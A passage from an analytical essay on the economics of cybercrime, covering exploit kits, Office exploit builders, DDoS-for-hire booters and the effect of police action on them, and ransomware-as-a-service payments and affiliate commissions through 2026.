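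For the second experiment, the researchers built computers typical of overlapping two-year periods between 2005 and 2013. For each period, they generated 30 random combinations from 247 versions of Firefox, Internet Explorer, Flash, Adobe Reader and Java, and installed them on versions of Windows of roughly the same age. They then ran every kit against every combination.

The kits infected computers with software from 2005 to 2009 at a fairly steady rate, but did much worse against newer software. Eleonore's infection rate peaked at about half of the computers with software from 2006 to 2008, then fell to its lowest level against software no more than two years newer. Bleeding Life did best against software from 2009 to 2011, around the time of its own release, and infected nothing newer. Only Crimepack and Shaman's Dream could infect computers with software from 2010 to 2012. Some kit developers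 seem to have aimed for a high infection rate over a short period, while others accepted a lower rate that lasted longer.

Six of the ten kits, including MPack, produced identical results throughout. They probably contained the same exploits, so a buyer would have gained no extra infections by paying more for one of them. Securelist's *Exploit Kits*, by the security company Kaspersky Lab, also found extensive copying. In the more than 16,000 files it compared, 41 percent of the flaws the kits attacked appeared in more than one kit.

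Kaspersky's researchers still concluded that a kit needed a high infection rate to become popular. Their main evidence was that two kits growing in popularity at the time, Crimepack and SEO Sploit Pack, used newer exploits than the market leaders. The laboratory results only partly support this. Crimepack stayed effective for longer than most kits. But a kit that Allodi and colleagues list as Seo, apparently SEO Sploit Pack, was one of the six that performed identically, and most of the other five were two or three years older.

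The experiment tested how kits fared against software of different ages but did not track real infections month by month. The researchers treated every software version as equally common and left out Chrome, and about a fifth of the Flash installations appeared to fail. These limitations affect the exact rates more than the general pattern that a kit without new exploits gradually runs out of computers it can infect.

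### Price and use in a Russian market

The histories of individual kits are not enough to separate the effect of price from the effect of quality. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) uses data from a Russian criminal forum, under the pseudonym RuMarket, to try to separate these effects. Gaining access to the forum took about six months of building a credible profile among hackers. Its members traded many of the best-known attack tools, including Blackhole. The records run from July 2010 to April 2017 and cover 89 exploits for 57 flaws, sold in 38 packages.

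| Product | Packages | Average price | Exploits per package | Price trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kits | 6 | $694 for about three weeks' rent | 6.8 | Falling |
| Malware with built-in exploits | 6 | $1,735 | 1.5 | Rising |
| Standalone exploits | 26 | $2,973 | 1.5 | No clear trend |

Kit prices fell by about 24 percent a year, assuming the logarithms in Allodi's trend line are natural. Malware package prices rose by about 54 percent a year. Prices of standalone exploits also seemed to rise, but the increase could be due to chance. The fall in kit prices is statistically significant but is based on only five kits, after Allodi excluded one unusually cheap kit as an outlier.

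Exploits were far cheaper in a kit than on their own. An exploit for Microsoft software cost an average of $116 as part of a kit and $2,802 on its own. However, customers only rented the kit, and its exploits were older. Half of the new exploits in kits reached the market more than 294 days after the flaw became public, compared with 75 days for standalone exploits. People who wanted newer exploits had to pay more and needed the skill to use them.

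To measure which exploits attackers used on a large scale, Allodi then checked whether the security company Symantec had recorded mass attacks using each exploit's flaw. To allow time for detection, Allodi included only the 78 exploits that sellers had offered at least a year earlier. Symantec had recorded mass attacks for 66 of them.

The analysis used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The fullest version of the model was:

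log(odds of mass attacks) = 6.754 + 1.101 × log(replies) − 1.013 × log(price) − 2.409 × (1 if the flaw is not critical, otherwise 0)

"Replies" is the number of forum posts responding to the seller's advertisement, and "price" is what the buyer paid for the whole package. A flaw is critical if it scores at least 9 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard severity scale.

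Doubling an exploit's price roughly halves the odds that it is used in mass attacks. Doubling the price raises its natural logarithm by 0.693. The coefficient on log price is −1.013, so the log odds fall by 0.702, which multiplies the odds by 0.496. For an exploit with the average odds in the sample, 66 to 12, the chance of mass use falls from 85 percent to 73 percent.

Severity has a larger effect. At the same price and number of replies, an exploit for a critical flaw has about 11 times the odds of one for a less serious flaw (*e*^2.409 = 11.1). The price would have to fall about elevenfold to raise the odds as much (2.409 / 1.013 = 2.378, and *e*^2.378 = 10.8). For example, a $2,200 package's exploit for a critical flaw would have roughly the same odds as a $200 package's exploit for a less serious one.

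These estimates are very imprecise, with standard errors of 0.444 for price and 0.830 for severity. The 95 percent confidence interval for a doubling of price runs from a 9 percent to a 73 percent reduction in the odds. For critical severity, it runs from about twice the odds to 57 times. The elevenfold figure is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so it is not a reliable exchange rate between price and effectiveness.

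A large part of the problem is that only 12 of the 78 exploits did not appear in mass attacks, and the model uses those 12 to estimate the effects of three factors. Four of the 12 were for critical flaws, so different results for two or three exploits could have changed the answer considerably. Some flaws also had exploits from several sellers, so the 78 cases were not fully independent. When Allodi repeated the analysis with one entry for each of 51 flaws, price remained statistically significant but severity narrowly missed the usual threshold.

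Severity is also a weak measure of effectiveness. It describes how much damage a flaw could allow, but an exploit for a critical flaw may work unreliably, or few people may have the vulnerable software. Some less severe flaws are useful only to an attacker who already has a program running on the victim's machine. Exploits for these flaws may be rare in mass attacks even if they work well, because they serve a different purpose. The infection rate would have been a better measure, but the market data did not include it.

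The price effect is also hard to interpret. The model does not control for package type, and the cheapest packages were mostly kits, which also required the least skill. Part of the apparent effect of price may therefore come from convenience. That would weaken the case for price alone but still support the importance of cost in the broad sense used here. Sellers may also have charged more for exploits they offered to only a few customers, whose attacks were too small for Symantec to count as mass use.

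Among exploits that were already good enough to sell, lower prices and more serious flaws were both associated with greater use. This makes it harder to argue that only one of the two factors matters, but all the data come from a single market, and Allodi states that they do not establish cause.

### Why lower prices did not save the kits

Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* reports that browser exploit kit activity fell by 94 percent between its peak in January 2016 and May of that year. Later in 2016 it recovered slightly, but in the first quarter of 2017 it was still about a tenth of its level in early 2016.

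One cause was the arrest of people connected to Angler, then the most widely used kit. Criminal markets usually recover from such losses as competitors take over the customers, and two other kits, RIG and Neutrino, grew for a while. Angler itself had thrived after the 2013 arrest of Paunch, the main figure behind Blackhole, whom a Russian court later sentenced to seven years in a penal colony (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016). But in 2016 no successor grew large enough to replace what the market had lost.

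Proofpoint's researchers put more weight on a shortage of usable flaws. Browser and operating-system makers were releasing fixes faster, and websites were abandoning Flash, Java and Silverlight, the plug-ins that kits relied on. On 12 May 2017, a year had passed since the last fix for a flaw that any major kit used. A computer that had received all of that year's updates was safe from nearly every commercial kit. The kits still worked better in countries where many people used pirated copies of Windows, which did not receive regular updates.

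In January 2013, Oracle tightened Java's default security settings, and browsers began to block the Java plug-in. New Java exploits on RuMarket dropped sharply after that year, while new exploits for Microsoft and Adobe products continued to appear at a steady rate. This difference suggests that attackers were responding to Java exploits becoming less effective, because a general decline in the market would have affected the other products too.

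Falling kit prices could not make up for a shortage of computers to infect. Suppose visitors cost $2 per thousand, which is within the range that traffic services paid, and an infected American computer sells for 12.5 cents. Even with a free kit, the customer loses money if fewer than 1.6 percent of visits lead to an infection. Infected computers in Asia sell for only 1.3 cents, so there the rate has to be above 15 percent. Spammers could tolerate far more failures because a customer making full use of a rented botnet could send about 600 emails for the price of one visitor.

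A ransomware gang earning $5.40 per infected machine could have broken even at a much lower infection rate, about 0.04 percent. For such a gang, the deciding factor was probably the return it could get elsewhere. Proofpoint found that attackers were turning to social engineering, or deceiving people into installing malware or giving away information. At the time, this worked far better than attacking browsers, and it did not require new flaws.

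Not every kit became cheaper. Trend Micro reports that Neutrino's price doubled from $3,500 to $7,000 a month when Angler began to fade. The falling prices on RuMarket came from a handful of mostly cheaper kits, so they may be a poor guide to the top of the market. Low prices could also have made the shortage worse by leaving sellers with less money for new exploits. After Paunch's arrest, his former associate raised the budget for buying exploits to $450,000, nine times the $50,000 a month that Paunch had reportedly been making.

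The kits spread because they gave less skilled criminals an easy way to exploit known flaws in the many computers that were poorly updated. Ten years later the kits were still easy to use, but they had declined because far fewer computers were vulnerable. Lower cost helped the kits spread only while they could infect enough visitors to be worth using.

### The switch to newer Office exploits

A similar trade existed in exploit builders, tools that produce Microsoft Office documents which criminals email to people to infect their computers. Szappanos (2018), in *Office Bugs on the Rise*, found that users had switched almost completely to new tools by the first quarter of 2018. Flaws no more than a year old accounted for 96 percent of the attacks that quarter, whereas a single flaw from 2012 had dominated the previous four years. Two of the best-known older builders had vanished from the data.

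The new tools were also cheap and easy to make. Earlier Office exploits had required expert knowledge, but an average programmer could exploit the flaws that researchers found in 2017. People published free builders on the code-sharing site GitHub, and many customers of commercial builders switched to them. One builder that cost $450 a year was little more than an attractive interface for the free code.

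For one of these flaws, effectiveness improved only a few days before cost fell. Spies and other targeted attackers had already been using the flaw for months when a gang that distributed banking malware began sending out exploits for it in bulk on 10 April 2017, a day before Microsoft released a fix. A free builder appeared on 18 April. About two weeks after the flaw became public, it accounted for more than three quarters of all attacks using document exploits.

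The gang could move quickly because it already had a system for sending malicious email and needed only to replace the attachment. Most other criminals joined after builders became available, and some had never shown an interest in Office exploits before. A powerful new exploit was therefore enough to produce many attacks, but it spread to many separate groups after easy and often free tools arrived.

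By early 2018 attackers had largely abandoned the flaw that had been popular the previous spring, even though free builders for it had appeared only recently. A newer flaw accounted for more than half of the attacks. The most active builder, ThreadKit, cost $800 and was behind a third of all incidents, although free alternatives existed. It combined several recent exploits in one document, so an attack could succeed if any of them worked. Its share of incidents probably overstates its share of users, because a few intensive campaigns produced many of the attacks, but at least some criminals were willing to pay for a tool that worked better than the free ones.

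## DDoS-for-hire services

Exploit kits changed in price, quality and convenience at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change attracted their users. The effects are easier to separate for DDoS-for-hire services, because the police or a company several times made these services harder to find, pay for or trust while the method of attack stayed the same.

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack sends a website or an internet connection so much traffic that legitimate users can't get through. Services that sell these attacks, known as booters or stressers, look like ordinary subscription websites. The customer opens an account, pays and enters the target's internet address, and the booter launches the attack. Many booters use reflection, in which they send badly configured machines small requests made to look as if they came from the victim, and the machines send much larger replies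 to the victim.

DDoS-for-hire services typically charge $10 to $20 a month, according to Collier, Thomas and colleagues in *Booting the Booters* (2019). That buys attacks strong enough to cut off a home connection or a website without specialist protection. After paying this small upfront fee, a subscriber can launch each attack with only a few clicks.

Booters record their customers and attacks in databases, many of which have leaked. Mohammad Karami, Youngsam Park and Damon McCoy used two of them in *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), one covering 18 months of Asylum Stresser and the other covering the first two weeks of Lizard Stresser. Collier and colleagues give attack counts from three more, which work out to about 1,700 attacks a day at one booter in 2014, 2,000 at vDOS in 2016 and at least 3,100 at Webstresser in the winter of 2017–18.

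vDOS had tens of thousands of users and reportedly earned its operators more than $600,000 in two years. If that income was steady and the 2016 log is typical, customers paid roughly 40 cents per attack. Webstresser had more than 136,000 registered users when police closed it in 2018, according to Kelly, in *DDoS Marketplace Shut Down After Europol Operation*. Sophos (2018) reports Europol's estimate that it was behind more than four million attacks.

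Most customers seem to have been young and unskilled, and many were gamers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions players who knock opponents offline and teenagers who disrupt online school exams. Attacks rise during school holidays, and in one study that Collier's group cites, 89 percent of American victims and 98 percent of British ones were home users. When police seized a group of booters in 2022, only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy, a basic way to hide an IP address.

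Booter operators were much like their customers. Those Hutchings and Clayton interviewed were mostly young men who found the business "easy money", and some had started out as customers. Customers usually wanted to annoy somebody rather than make a profit, so they had little reason to go to much trouble.

### When booters became harder to use

To measure how outside events affected booters, Collier and colleagues used honeypots, machines that pose as badly configured servers. When a booter tries to bounce traffic off a honeypot, the machine records the victim's address. The researchers fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts, to the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. The model accounted for steady growth and seasonal variation. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions, and found five that matched publicised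 events.

| Date | Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | HackForums closes its booter market | 30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017 | Court sentences a man linked to vDOS | 24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018 | Police shut down Webstresser | 21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018 | Court sentences a creator of the Mirai botnet | 40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018 | FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks |

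The researchers found the falls in attacks first and then looked for events to explain them, which creates a real risk of coincidence. Their timeline lists about a dozen arrests, closures and sentences in under three years, so even a random dip would often have fallen near one. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After police closed Webstresser, attacks fell clearly in the United States and much of Europe but not in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled, probably in revenge.

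The HackForums closure is the most useful of the five for separating cost from effectiveness. HackForums was a large English-language hacking forum where booters advertised and customers compared them. In October 2016 its owner removed the booter section and banned the adverts. Anyone who already knew of a working booter could still use it, but newcomers had more trouble finding one. Attacks on British targets fell by 48 percent and stayed low for 15 weeks.

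Other events may have contributed. Police had arrested vDOS's alleged operators seven weeks before the closure. In September, someone had also published the source code of Mirai, which attacks from a botnet of hijacked household devices. Some attackers may have switched to Mirai, and the honeypots could not detect its direct attacks.

Payment was another obstacle. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, vDOS lost many of its customers. Only 11 percent of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier's group cites. Some of the rest would probably have stopped anyway, and others may have found a booter that still took PayPal. Even so, the trouble of getting Bitcoin seems to have put off many people who had been willing to pay the subscription.

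The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) also tried to change what potential customers believed. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, assuming that attackers often live in the same country as their victims. They scaled both countries' attack counts so that each equalled 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the British trend line had a slope of 3.2 and the American one 5.3. While the adverts ran, the British slope fell to −0.1 and the American slope rose to 6.8.

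The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, and growth resumed within a few months after they ended. Since British attacks stopped growing but did not collapse, the researchers infer that the adverts mainly put off new users. They doubt that these people were carefully weighing the risk of arrest. Many booter users believed the attacks were harmless and effectively legal, and the adverts contradicted that belief. Vu and colleagues report that similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term results.

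These events changed how easily people could find or pay for a booter, or how safe they felt using one. Advertised prices appear to have stayed at around $20 a month or less, although neither study tracked them from week to week. The events are therefore good evidence that attackers respond to effort and risk, but they show little about how attackers would respond to higher prices.

Attack strength also varied somewhat. When one booter closes, its customers can overwhelm smaller ones, which then stop working properly, so part of the fall in attacks after a seizure may reflect worse service. Worse service is less likely to explain the effects of the HackForums ban or the British adverts, because neither took down the booters' own websites.

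### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022, the FBI, the NCA and the Dutch police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains. Vu and colleagues tracked the effect in four datasets: two networks of honeypots, attack alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the running totals that booters publish about themselves.

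The researchers put the fall in attacks after the first wave of seizures at 20 to 40 percent, though their model estimates range from 13 percent in the booters' own totals to 43 percent in one honeypot network. The fall lasted six weeks at most. Part of it may have been seasonal, since two of the four datasets also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable seizure. The second wave had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

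Many seized booters came back quickly, as some ransomware groups have done. Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in the second wave returned.

The booters' new domains received 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones had, even though most had nearly identical names. Yet the total number of attacks recovered. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, had survived both waves, and new booters opened.

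Heavy users may also have kept the number of attacks up. Some booters sell their capacity to others through automated requests, and months after the first seizures, one seized service was still receiving requests from a single account for three-hour attacks on a few targets. The researchers suspect the account belonged to a reseller. Attacks could therefore recover even if some casual users never returned. Visits are also an imperfect measure, because some customers may have moved to booters missing from the researchers' traffic data.

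The NCA also set up fake booters, which displayed a warning to anyone who registered. They received only about 7,000 visits in two months, but they gave customers a reason to distrust every unfamiliar service. HackForums users had once dismissed the British police as incapable, but after the operation some discussed their fear of arrest, and the belief that booters were legal had become much less common.

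### Larger attacks and the number of users

If stronger attacks attract users, the number of attacks should rise when a more powerful method becomes available. This appears to have happened in 2017 and 2018, when most of the growth that Collier and colleagues recorded came from reflection through LDAP, a protocol for looking up directory entries. LDAP servers send especially large replies to small requests, so a booter can produce more traffic from the same equipment.

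LDAP, a stronger attack method, may have helped booters expand elsewhere, but it was not enough to increase the number of attacks in China or Britain. In China, LDAP attacks largely replaced an older type, and the total stayed about the same. Attacks on British targets relied almost entirely on LDAP from mid-2017, yet their number stopped growing while the NCA's adverts ran.

The largest attacks have since grown far beyond what an ordinary customer needs. In May 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from DDoS attacks, blocked a then-record attack of 7.3 terabits per second (Tbps). Later that year, according to Cloudflare, a botnet called Aisuru reached 29.7 Tbps using an estimated one to four million hijacked devices. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* describes a new record of 31.4 Tbps in the last quarter of the year.

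An attack of 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server or website, according to Cloudflare (2026). The record attack was 314,000 times larger, but the extra traffic doesn't help someone who wants to disconnect an opponent from a game. Greater strength is useful mainly against well-protected targets, which few booter customers seem to attack.

Attacks became both larger and more common in 2025, when their number more than doubled. In the third quarter of 2026, very large attacks became rarer while attacks overall became more common. Cloudflare blocked 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Attacks of all sizes averaged about 5,300 an hour in the first half of the year and more than 8,200 an hour in the third quarter.

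In that third quarter, Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million attacks on networks, about three times as many as a year earlier. Ninety-eight percent were below one gigabit per second, and 96 percent ended within ten minutes. The company regards short, small and frequent attacks as typical of booters. The figures cover only the networks Cloudflare protects, but they suggest that ordinary DDoS attacks can multiply without the very large ones.

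The reason the giant attacks declined is less clear. Cloudflare suggests that police action against Aisuru and three other botnets may have been responsible. But the police acted in March, and the number of giant attacks then rose sixfold before it fell. Large botnets could also help ordinary customers if the botnets' owners rent out small parts of them cheaply.

Nobody has published a consistent count of booter users over these years. In *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, Greig (2026) reports that a service seized that September had more than 550,000 users, about four times as many as Webstresser in 2018. Databases that police obtained by April 2026 contained more than three million accounts, according to The Hacker News (2026), but police identified only about 75,000 users in that month's operation. One person can open several accounts, and many people who register may never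 buy an attack, so these totals cannot show whether the number of active users grew along with the attacks.

A minority of customers may still pay much more for stronger attacks. NightmareStresser's plans ranged in price from €25 to €19,999.

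## Ransomware-as-a-service

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker then demands money for the key. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group of operators writes and maintains the software, while affiliates use it to attack victims and split the ransoms with the operators. Unlike most booter customers, who pay a few dollars to annoy someone and expect no financial return, ransomware users expect a profit, so they can give up a large part of their income for a better tool and still make money.

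### From floppy disks to Bitcoin

The earliest famous case, the AIDS Trojan of 1989, arrived by post on floppy disks and displayed a demand for $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama. Its encryption was easy to reverse, and researchers soon gave away a program that did so. The postal address also gave the police a lead. By 2008 attackers had better encryption, and researchers could not break the key in a program called Gpcode. But its makers still had to collect ransoms through payment companies, which could freeze an account or identify its owner.

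CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, combined sound encryption with payment in Bitcoin. According to Trend Micro, it reached some victims through the Blackhole exploit kit. The encryption made CryptoLocker more effective because victims without backups could recover their files only by paying. Bitcoin reduced one of the attackers' costs, the risk of arrest. It also made CryptoLocker more effective because no bank could refuse or reverse the payment. Spammers had recently lost much of their trade in counterfeit software because they depended on banks to collect payments.

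Individual ransoms were small. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) traced $42.3 million to CryptoLocker's Bitcoin addresses, but some of that may not have been ransom. The figures for a later program, CryptoWall, are clearer. The 3,730 payments that matched its ransom demands totaled $2.2 million, or about $595 each.

Many other criminals copied the method. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) counts 505 known ransomware families, almost all of which demanded Bitcoin. That is some evidence of wide adoption, though one person could produce several families by modifying leaked or shared code.

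### Free kits and larger ransoms

In 2015 a service called Tox let anyone create ransomware on a website for free, and its operator kept 20 percent of any ransom. Tox reduced the money and skill a beginner needed, but its encryption was no better than CryptoLocker's, so it is an example of lower cost rather than greater effectiveness.

Free kits took time to take over the market. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) dates the first reports of ransomware-as-a-service to 2016, slightly later than Tox, and finds that it became widespread only in 2019. By then many affiliates had switched from demanding a fixed sum from whoever opened an infected email to breaking into companies. They set the ransom according to what the victim could afford, sometimes after reading its financial records. These attacks took more work, but each success brought in far more money, so the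 change counts as greater effectiveness.

Oosthoek and colleagues collected 13,497 ransom payments through a public tracker. The 71 groups that ran their own ransomware received $5.5 million, and the 16 that worked with affiliates received $95.7 million. The meat company JBS alone paid $11 million in 2021, twice the total for all 71 independent groups. The tracker relies partly on victims' reports and may overstate the share of some groups, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

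Companies with good backups could still refuse to pay. In late 2019 a group called Maze began to publish files it had stolen from victims who refused, and other groups soon copied it. Backups don't protect against publication, so this second threat made ransomware still more effective by giving more victims a reason to pay.

Affiliates also began to buy access to networks. Sellers called initial access brokers break into a company's network, keep a way back in and sell it. The buyer doesn't need the time or skill to break in, so this counts as a reduction in cost under the rule for packaging.

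*Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) cites estimates by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that ransomware payments totalled $220 million in 2019 and $905 million in 2020. Free kits had been available for four years by then, but attackers had only recently begun targeting large organisations and stealing data. This timing suggests that greater effectiveness drove the increase in payments. The payment totals are weaker evidence of how many attackers there were, because a few gangs demanding larger ransoms could have produced the same totals. The increase also coincided with the start of the Covid pandemic.

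### What affiliates pay

An affiliate normally pays nothing for the software until a victim pays a ransom. To see what difference this makes, suppose an attacker plans ten break-ins that each cost $1,000 in access and time. One in ten leads to a payment, and the average ransom is $100,000.

| | Software costs $15,000 | Operators take 20% of ransoms |
|---|---|---|
| Spending needed before the first result | $16,000 | $1,000 |
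| Average profit from ten attempts | $75,000 | $70,000 |
| Loss if nobody pays (a 35% chance) | $25,000 | $10,000 |

The revenue share costs more on average, but people without $16,000 can join, and they lose less if they are unlucky. The operators earn nothing from an affiliate who fails.

Affiliates still care about quality when there is no upfront cost. If the operators' share is *s*, an affiliate keeps (1 − *s*)*pv* from the average attempt, before expenses. In the example, a programme that took 10 percent would leave the affiliate $9,000 per attempt, and one that took nothing would leave only $1,000 more. A rival programme whose faster encryption or better negotiators raised the chance of payment from 10 to 15 percent could take 40 percent of every ransom and still leave the affiliate $9,000.

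Cable and colleagues say that affiliates move freely between groups according to commission, type of ransomware and availability. The researchers traced ransoms on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, to see how each payment was split. LockBit's affiliates typically kept about 80 percent, as LockBit advertised. NetWalker reportedly offered 80 to 90 percent, but its affiliates' actual share ranged from 50 to 95 percent. Affiliates tended to keep a larger share of larger ransoms, which suggests that operators were competing for people who could break into rich companies.

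A ransomware programme could succeed without a low commission. GandCrab, which appeared in 2018, took 30 to 40 percent, according to Fisher, Pieri and colleagues in *Vendor Communication Themes in Darknet Ransomware-as-a-Service (RaaS) Advertisements*. They call it one of the most successful programmes and attribute its success to constant improvements, such as the ability to work without an internet connection.

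These programmes are very expensive per successful attack. The median ransom in Cable and colleagues' data was $254,000, and a 20 percent share of that is $50,800. This figure is probably too high for a typical attack, since their method of finding payments missed many small ones. Even so, exploit kit customers paid far less for each infected computer. Affiliates accept the price because it comes out of the ransom.

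Offering the software for free attracts time-wasters and undercover police, so the more selective programmes vet applicants. Applicants may need a reputation on a criminal forum or proof of earlier attacks. LockBit also asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit, which counted towards its share of their future ransoms. These conditions bring back some of the upfront cost that the revenue share removed, though established criminals can meet them more easily than beginners.

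Requiring a deposit did not ensure that affiliates were competent. After police got into LockBit's systems in 2024, the UK's National Crime Agency identified 194 affiliates and found that up to 114 of them had apparently never received a ransom. All affiliates had the same software, so most of those 114 must have failed either to break into a network or to get the victim to pay.

### Cheap kits on the open market

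People who want ransomware without going through an interview can look for it on darknet markets, which are hidden websites where vendors sell drugs, stolen data and other illegal goods. If a low price were enough to spread a tool, ransomware should have sold well there.

Per Håkon Meland, Yara Bayoumy and Guttorm Sindre watched darknet markets and forums for two years. In *The Ransomware-as-a-Service economy within the darknet* (2020), they reported that few ransomware products were for sale compared with other illegal digital goods, and that their authenticity was often doubtful. They concluded that ransomware-as-a-service was a "modest threat relative to popular opinion".

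The paper's conclusion holds up much better for the open market than for ransomware in general, where it looks badly wrong because total ransom payments quadrupled in the year the paper came out. The groups that took most of the money had little reason to sell to strangers for a small fee when they could recruit a few capable affiliates and take a percentage.

Fisher and colleagues dispute the finding, arguing that Meland's team examined too few products and markets. In their own search, Fisher's team found 105 advertisements from 49 vendors on 26 markets, with prices from $1 to $1,437 and an average of $75.10. They see the trade as extensive and growing.

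The 105 advertisements show that vendors hoped to sell ransomware, but they are weak evidence that many people used it. Each product's recorded sales multiplied by its price came to between nothing and $3,000. The study presents this as the income a buyer could expect from an attack, but it is the vendor's revenue. At the average price, $3,000 is only 40 sales. The researchers also did not buy any of the products, so they could not tell whether the software worked.

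Sophos' *Junk gun ransomware* describes a similar trade on forums for less skilled criminals. The name compares the products to cheap, badly made handguns. Most of the 19 programs were crude and sold for a single payment, with the seller taking no share of the ransom. SoS-VO's *Cheap Ransomware for Sale on Dark Web Marketplaces Is Changing the Way* gives their median price as $375, compared with more than $1,000 for some affiliate kits. None of the 19 appeared on an index of known ransomware groups, but buyers may still have used them against individuals and small businesses in attacks that never made the news.

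Cheap kits also have technical weaknesses. Fisher and colleagues point out that a novice cannot adapt the software to an unfamiliar network, and that when many buyers use the same code, a defence that stops it in one place will probably stop it elsewhere.

The selective programmes earned far more. US financial institutions must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) identifies 267 ransomware variants in these reports. The ten highest-earning variants accounted for about $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion in payments. ALPHV, also called BlackCat, took $395.3 million and LockBit took $252.4 million, each from 353 incidents.

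A variant could be common without earning much. Phobos appeared in 202 incidents, more than half as many as LockBit, but brought in only $13.3 million. Its median payment was $32,500, compared with $156,880 for LockBit and $258,896 for ALPHV.

### The record since 2019

Nobody has a count of active affiliates, so the evidence of adoption is the payments that investigators can trace, the incidents that banks report and the victims that gangs name online. The table combines Chainalysis's totals, FinCEN's incidents and the payment rates that Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* takes from Chainalysis.

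| Year | Total payments (Chainalysis) | Share of victims who paid (Chainalysis) | US incidents (FinCEN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $220 million | – | – |
| 2020 | $905 million | – | – |
| 2021 | $983 million | – | 1,403 |
| 2022 | $567 million | 78.9% | 1,206 |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 72.2% | 1,512 |
| 2024 | $892 million | 63.8% | 1,476 |
| 2025 | $820 million | 28.8% | – |

Chainalysis usually raises its latest annual total for ransomware payments as it links more Bitcoin addresses to ransomware. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and it expects the 2025 figure to approach or exceed $900 million. Payments have probably been roughly flat since 2024, below their 2023 peak.

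The payment rates are less certain. Chainalysis's rate fell by more than half in a single year, which would be a very large change in how companies behave. The *Cyber Extortion Review* from Coveware by Veeam, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, shows a longer and steadier decline, with seven annual averages that fall from 77.25 to 24 percent. Coveware sees only victims who hire it, and they may not be typical, but its latest annual average is close to Chainalysis's 28.8 percent.

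### The takedown of LockBit

In February 2024, police from several countries took control of LockBit's servers in Operation Cronos. US authorities had disrupted ALPHV two months earlier. LockBit and ALPHV were two of the three most frequently reported variants in FinCEN's data, so if affiliates had depended on a particular tool, the number of attacks should have dropped sharply.

Reported ransomware incidents in the United States fell by only 2 percent in 2024, but payments fell by a third, from about $1.1 billion to $734 million. The average payment per incident also fell by about a third, while the median fell by 11 percent, so most of the lost income must have come from the largest ransoms. These figures, from FinCEN, include attempted payments and miss anything banks did not notice, but Chainalysis found a similar pattern worldwide. Campus Technology's *Attackers Change Tactics as Ransomware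 Payoffs Decline* (2025) summarises the Chainalysis findings: attack volume held steady, while police action and victims' reluctance to pay disrupted the trade.

Affiliates could replace the software quickly by joining another programme, and LockBit opened a new website within a week. Victims' trust was harder to regain, since victims were often paying for a promise to delete stolen files. Police found that LockBit had kept files belonging to companies that had paid.

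That discovery undermined a common argument for paying. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), many lawyers and security advisers had assumed that LockBit would keep its word because its income depended on doing so. Victims could not check, and the files stayed out of sight long enough for the advice to seem sound, until a police raid showed that it was wrong.

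In June 2026, victims got another reason to doubt that paying would keep their stolen data private. Attackers stole millions of customer records through Klue, a software supplier, and reportedly received a ransom to delete them. A separate criminal group then turned out to have samples of the data and the names of the affected companies. That quarter, only 15 percent of Coveware's clients who faced data theft alone paid, and the overall payment rate was the lowest Coveware had recorded. The threat to leak stolen data had made ransomware more effective in 2019, but it now worked much less well, although stealing the data was no harder than before.

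### More attacks for the same money

Gangs claimed 50 percent more victims in 2025 than in 2024, while traced payments fell by 8 percent, according to Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Income per claimed victim therefore fell by 39 percent. If the 2025 total eventually reaches $900 million, the fall will still be about a third. In the attacker's sum, *n* rose while *pv* fell.

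Part of the increase in victims may not be real. Gangs name victims on leak sites to pressure those who haven't paid, so more refusals would produce more names even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Coveware's last two annual averages imply that the share of victims who refused rose from 69.75 to 76 percent, which alone would add about 9 percent to the number of names. Some gangs also reposted old victims or copied them from other groups. These explanations probably account for some of the 50 percent increase, but explaining all of it would require many false or repeated claims.

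A fall in income per attack does not force affiliates to stop if they were earning far more than they spent. The median ransom in Chainalysis's data was $59,556 in 2025. After paying 20 percent to the operators, an affiliate would keep about $47,600. Darkweb IQ, a company that monitors access brokers, told Chainalysis that the average price of access to a network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. To cover the cost of access, an affiliate would have needed about 3 in 100 victims to pay at the old price, but would need fewer than 1 in 100 at the new price. This estimate leaves out the affiliate's time, which is probably a larger expense, but it shows why attacks can continue when most victims refuse to pay.

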